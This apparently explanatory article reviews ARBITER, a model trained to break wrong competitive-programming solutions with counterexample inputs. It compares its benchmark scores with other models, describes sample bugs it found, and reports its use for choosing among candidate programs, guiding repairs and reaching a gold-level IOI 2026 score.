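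| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 81.5 | 91.9 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.0 | 67.1 | 94.5 | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.1 | 113 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3 | 57.3 | 91.2 | 79.0 | 66.3 | 84.7 | 26 |
| ARBITER, tools | 61.5 | 50.7 | 96.6 | 79.4 | 62.7 | 87.4 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, tools | 56.4 | 49.4 | 92.8 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 83.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.2 | 38.9 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 51.9 | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, tools | 41.3 | 31.5 | 79.4 | 45.9 | 40.6 | 71.4 | 0.63 |
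| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.5 | 22.0 | 55.0 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 70.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1 | 20.1 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 26.6 | 65.0 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.7 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 21.7 | 16.1 | 65.1 | 0.11 |

ARBITER was trained from Qwen3.6-35B, so three of the rows are stages of the same model. Tools raised its overall hack success rate from 16.1% to 40.6%, and training then raised it to 62.7%. Tools also nearly doubled the rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but in REFUTE, running code noticeably helped only R1. Models from 2026 apparently make much better use of a sandbox than those from early 2025 did.

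The comparison is therefore uneven, because ARBITER had tools and the two leading models didn't. They still broke more programs overall, and with tools they would probably do better still. ARBITER's main advantage is its price. By these estimates, which leave out the cost of reading the input and running the tools, one review by Opus costs as much as about 250 by ARBITER.

The overall rate mainly reflects UOJ-Bench, which supplies more than 70% of the wrong programs. ARBITER does better on USACO-JUDGE alone, where its verdict accuracy is higher than Opus's. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B without tools have a lower verdict accuracy than a model that rejects every program.

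On the hard part of UOJ-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B broke 20.1% of the targets when it had to decide whether each one was buggy, and 20.2% when Xu and colleagues told it that they all were.

Covert errors are also less of an obstacle than they were. Every model that Xu and colleagues tested on both parts of UOJ-Bench broke at least 23% fewer hard targets than easy ones. The drop is 13% for Opus 4.8 and only 2% for GPT-5.5, so the official tests are a poor indicator of how hard an error is for GPT-5.5 to find.

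Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but there seem to be no published scores for them on either benchmark. They would have little room to improve on the hard part of USACO-JUDGE, where GPT-5.5 already breaks 92% of the wrong programs.

### Where the attacks fail

An attack succeeds only if the model submits a generator, the generator runs, the input is legal, and the input breaks the target. Deng and colleagues report the success rate at each stage among the attacks that got that far. For the hard targets in UOJ-Bench, the rates for Opus 4.8 multiply to

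$$0.7532\times1.0000\times0.9908\times0.8987\approx0.671,$$

and those for GPT-5.5 to

$$0.8905\times0.9944\times0.9888\times0.8795\approx0.770.$$

The next table shows what happened to every 100 hard targets.

| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model submitted no generator | 24.7 | 11.0 |
| The generator failed to run | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| The input was illegal | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The target handled the input correctly | 7.6 | 10.6 |
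| The input broke the target | 67.1 | 77.0 |

Opus never attacked three quarters of the targets it missed. It broke 89% of the programs it did attack, a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.5's. If it had attacked as many programs as GPT-5.5 at that rate, it would have broken about 79% of all targets and ranked first. This estimate is optimistic, because the programs it didn't attack were probably harder to break.

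Opus must have accepted many of these programs as correct, but it may have submitted no generator for others because it never gave a usable answer. The UOJ-Bench figures can't separate the two cases. The figures for the hard part of USACO-JUDGE can, because they include how often the model was right when it accepted a program. There, Opus wrongly accepted about 12 of the 420 officially rejected programs and seems to have given no valid verdict on about 31 more. GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 16 and almost always gave a verdict. Opus's answers were even longer on the hard part of UOJ-Bench, averaging 54,000 tokens compared with 41,000, so unfinished answers may explain a good part of its losses there too.

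These two models rarely produce illegal inputs, which ruined many attacks in REFUTE. ARBITER still loses about 4 in 100 hard UOJ-Bench targets that way. Its other losses are split fairly evenly between programs it doesn't attack and legal inputs that the target handles correctly. On the hard part of USACO-JUDGE, training raised the share of wrong programs the model attacked from 70% to 92%, and the share of its legal inputs that broke the target from 73% to 87%.

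### Two programs that the official tests had accepted

Some of the programs that ARBITER broke had full marks from USACO. One of them solves a problem about cows that play a variant of rock, paper, scissors, each with a fixed strategy. After the main calculation, it puts cows with the same strategy into groups and runs a loop for each group. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
for group in groups_of_identical_cows:
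    c = size(group)
    for i in range(c * c):
        t = t + i
```

For small groups this takes no time, and evidently none of the official tests contains a very large one. ARBITER first looked for wrong outputs. It compared the program with a brute-force solution on 2,000 random cases and found no difference, so it turned to running time and noticed the `c * c`. There can be up to 200,000 cows. If all of them have the same strategy, they form a single group, and the loop runs

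$$200{,}000^2 = 40{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

times. The correct answer for this input is 0, because every game ends in a tie, but the program runs out of time before printing it. The input takes only a few lines of Python to generate.

Random testing would almost certainly have missed this error, because cows with random strategies fall into many small groups and the error appears only when one group is huge.

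The second program has to construct a list of numbers that meets conditions such as "the smallest number from position 2 to position 5 is 7". It stores the required minimum for each position in an array initially filled with zeros, and later treats a zero as "no condition here", even though zero is also a legal minimum. If the list has one number and its minimum must be 0, the list containing just 0 is a valid answer, but the program ignores the condition and prints −1, meaning that no answer exists. ARBITER's counterexample is three short lines long.

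As with `best = 0` in the largest-sum program, the mistake is a starting value that can also occur as real data. An experienced test author would probably think to test for it, but the official tests didn't catch it.

Deng and colleagues count an officially accepted program as wrong once a model has broken it, which raises the total number of wrong programs used to calculate that model's score. The percentages for GPT-5.5 on the hard part fit a total of 436 wrong programs, not 420, so it must have broken 16 of the 210 officially accepted ones, or 7.6%. The percentages for Opus 4.8 give the same number. USACO uses only 10 to 20 tests per problem, so it isn't surprising that some errors get through. The rate may not hold for accepted USACO programs in general, because the researchers chose programs that differed from each other. A loose validator for one or two problems could also have added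 false successes.

### Programs by people and programs by models

Five human and five machine authors worked on the same problems in USACO-JUDGE, so it could show whether models find it easier to break programs written by people or by models. But Deng and colleagues don't report results by author, and the released data don't record who wrote each program.

The training results offer some indirect evidence that what ARBITER learns from models' mistakes also applies to people's. It trained only on programs written by models, yet training raised its hack success rate on the hard part of UOJ-Bench, where the programs were submitted by the site's users, from 31.5% to 50.7%. The gain was larger, at 33.5 points, on the hard part of USACO-JUDGE, which has programs of both kinds. But the errors in UOJ-Bench's hard part are covert and nearly all those in USACO-JUDGE are overt, so the larger gain doesn't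 show that models' programs are easier to break.

### Choosing among candidates

A verifier can also help a model that writes many programs for a problem and has to submit one. Deng and colleagues had two Qwen models write 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench and in OJBench, another collection of contest problems. ARBITER reviewed each program separately, and they picked one at random from those it accepted. In a second version, ARBITER reviewed each program eight times, and they chose among the programs with the most acceptances. If ARBITER accepted none, they picked at random from all 64.

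The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen program was correct. "Best possible" means always choosing a correct program when there is one.

| Programs | Random choice | Best earlier method | One review each | Eight reviews each | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, OJBench | 28.9 | 34.9 | 43.6 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
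| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 74.7 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, OJBench | 37.1 | 48.6 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 62.1 |

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* has the best earlier method in all four rows, which searches for inputs on which the candidate programs behave differently. ARBITER instead judges each program separately, so it can reject a program even when most of the candidates share its mistake.

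The two methods chose from different sets of programs, because Deng and colleagues generated new ones and took the earlier results from the published paper. Random choice succeeds at nearly the same rate in both sets, so the comparison is reasonable, but the methods differ in computing effort. At the average cost measured on the two benchmarks, reviewing 64 programs once would cost about $0.29 per problem, and reviewing them eight times would cost about $2.30.

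In these experiments, ARBITER accepted 88.8% of the smaller Qwen model's correct programs and only 3.6% of its wrong ones. Even that low error rate is a problem when correct programs are rare. If only one of 64 programs were correct, ARBITER would accept about 2.3 wrong ones on average. If its errors were also independent, a random pick from the accepted programs would be right only about 35% of the time. Repeated reviews help because a wrong program is then a contender only if ARBITER accepts it as often as the correct one. This fits the results on OJBench, where correct programs are rarer and the eighth review still helped.

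### What a model needs in order to repair a program

Deng and colleagues also used ARBITER's output as feedback for repairing programs. Two models, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, started from eight programs per problem and revised each up to eight times. In some runs the models received no feedback, and in others they received the official verdict and score. In the rest, they received ARBITER's verdict with its diagnosis, its input generator, or both.

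The table shows average scores out of 100 for the 30 problems above the lowest division, calculated from the published averages for each difficulty level.

| Feedback | Qwen3.6-35B, one submission | Qwen3.6-35B, up to eight | GPT-OSS-120B, one submission | GPT-OSS-120B, up to eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 40.4 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| None | 29.7 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
| Official verdict and score | 39.5 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 68.3 |
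| ARBITER's verdict and generator | 48.3 | 52.9 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 53.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 71.0 |
| ARBITER's verdict, diagnosis and generator | 51.1 | 56.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

The columns for one submission favour ARBITER, because the model could keep revising the program until ARBITER accepted a version, whereas with official feedback it revised once and submitted the result. The columns for up to eight submissions are a fairer comparison, and in those the diagnosis beat the official feedback by about three points for both models. The runs without feedback show that much of the improvement over the starting programs comes from having more attempts.

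The diagnosis helped more than the counterexample, leading to higher scores in ten of the twelve combinations of model, difficulty and number of submissions. Adding the generator to the diagnosis brought no consistent gain. This seems odd at first, because the counterexample is the part that the judge can check and that earned the reward.

The form of the feedback probably explains much of this result. The repairing model saw the generator's code but not the correct output, so it had to work out both what the input was and what the program should have printed. Prasad and colleagues also gave their models the expected output, and those tests clearly helped. Qwen3.6-35B also received a generator in only 51% of reviews and GPT-OSS-120B in only 27%, partly because ARBITER doesn't write one for a program it accepts. The result therefore doesn't show that failing tests are useless for repair.

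### Were the diagnoses right?

The training reward doesn't check whether a diagnosis is correct, so three competitive programmers assessed 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses of programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, 100 from each USACO division. They judged 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too vague to be useful. All three gave every diagnosis the same label before any discussion, which is unusually high agreement for a task like this.

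The 83% success rate includes 169 programs that ARBITER had rightly called correct. It rejected 228 of the others, and its explanation was right for 163 of them, or 71%. A model that relies on these explanations to repair programs would be misled, or at least not helped, more than a quarter of the time. The most common error, with 37 cases, was to claim without a counterexample that a program with full marks had a bug. In another 21 cases, ARBITER discussed how a program would behave when run, although the program didn't compile.

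Of the 163 correct explanations, 134 identified the responsible code, and 88 of those also included a fix. In one case, the program updated a record before reading the old value it still needed, and the suggested fix was to swap the two steps. Another 12 explanations described only the symptom. For example, one was that a program gave each of two equally likely positions a probability of 3/4, with no reason given for the error.

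The audit also supports using counterexamples as the reward. Among programs that compile, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and for 10.3% of the incorrect or vague ones. So a working counterexample usually comes with a correct diagnosis, though a diagnosis can be correct even when the counterexample fails. The researchers didn't audit the model before training, so we can't tell how much the reward improved its diagnoses.

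### The 2026 informatics olympiad

The last test used problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual programming contest for school students. Nearly 400 contestants took part in August 2026, and the winner scored 498.27 out of 600, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A gold medal required 361.12 points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each part counts.

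Reviews by ARBITER don't count as submissions, so a model can revise its programs before submitting them. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write 50 programs for each problem, or for each part of a problem that they treated separately. The model then revised each program up to five times, stopping when ARBITER accepted it. The expected score was 240.5 before any revision, 356.9 after one round and 385.5 after four, which is above the gold threshold. With feedback from the official judge and the same limit of 50 submissions, the expected score was 334.6.

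The 51-point difference can't be credited to ARBITER alone. With official feedback, every revision uses up a submission, so that setup started with ten programs per problem and submitted up to five versions of each. The ARBITER setup had at least five times as many starting programs, plus computing time for the reviews. The comparison lacks a third setup in which GPT-OSS-120B revises 50 programs without feedback. On the USACO problems, revision without feedback produced about two thirds of the gain that ARBITER's diagnoses did, so it might have come close to official feedback here.

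A specialised solver did much better on the same problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports 535.4 points for Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, 37 more than the best human score. This 550-billion-parameter model generated, evaluated and revised many programs under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. ARBITER's lower score still shows how far a much weaker solver can get when another model checks its programs before it submits them.
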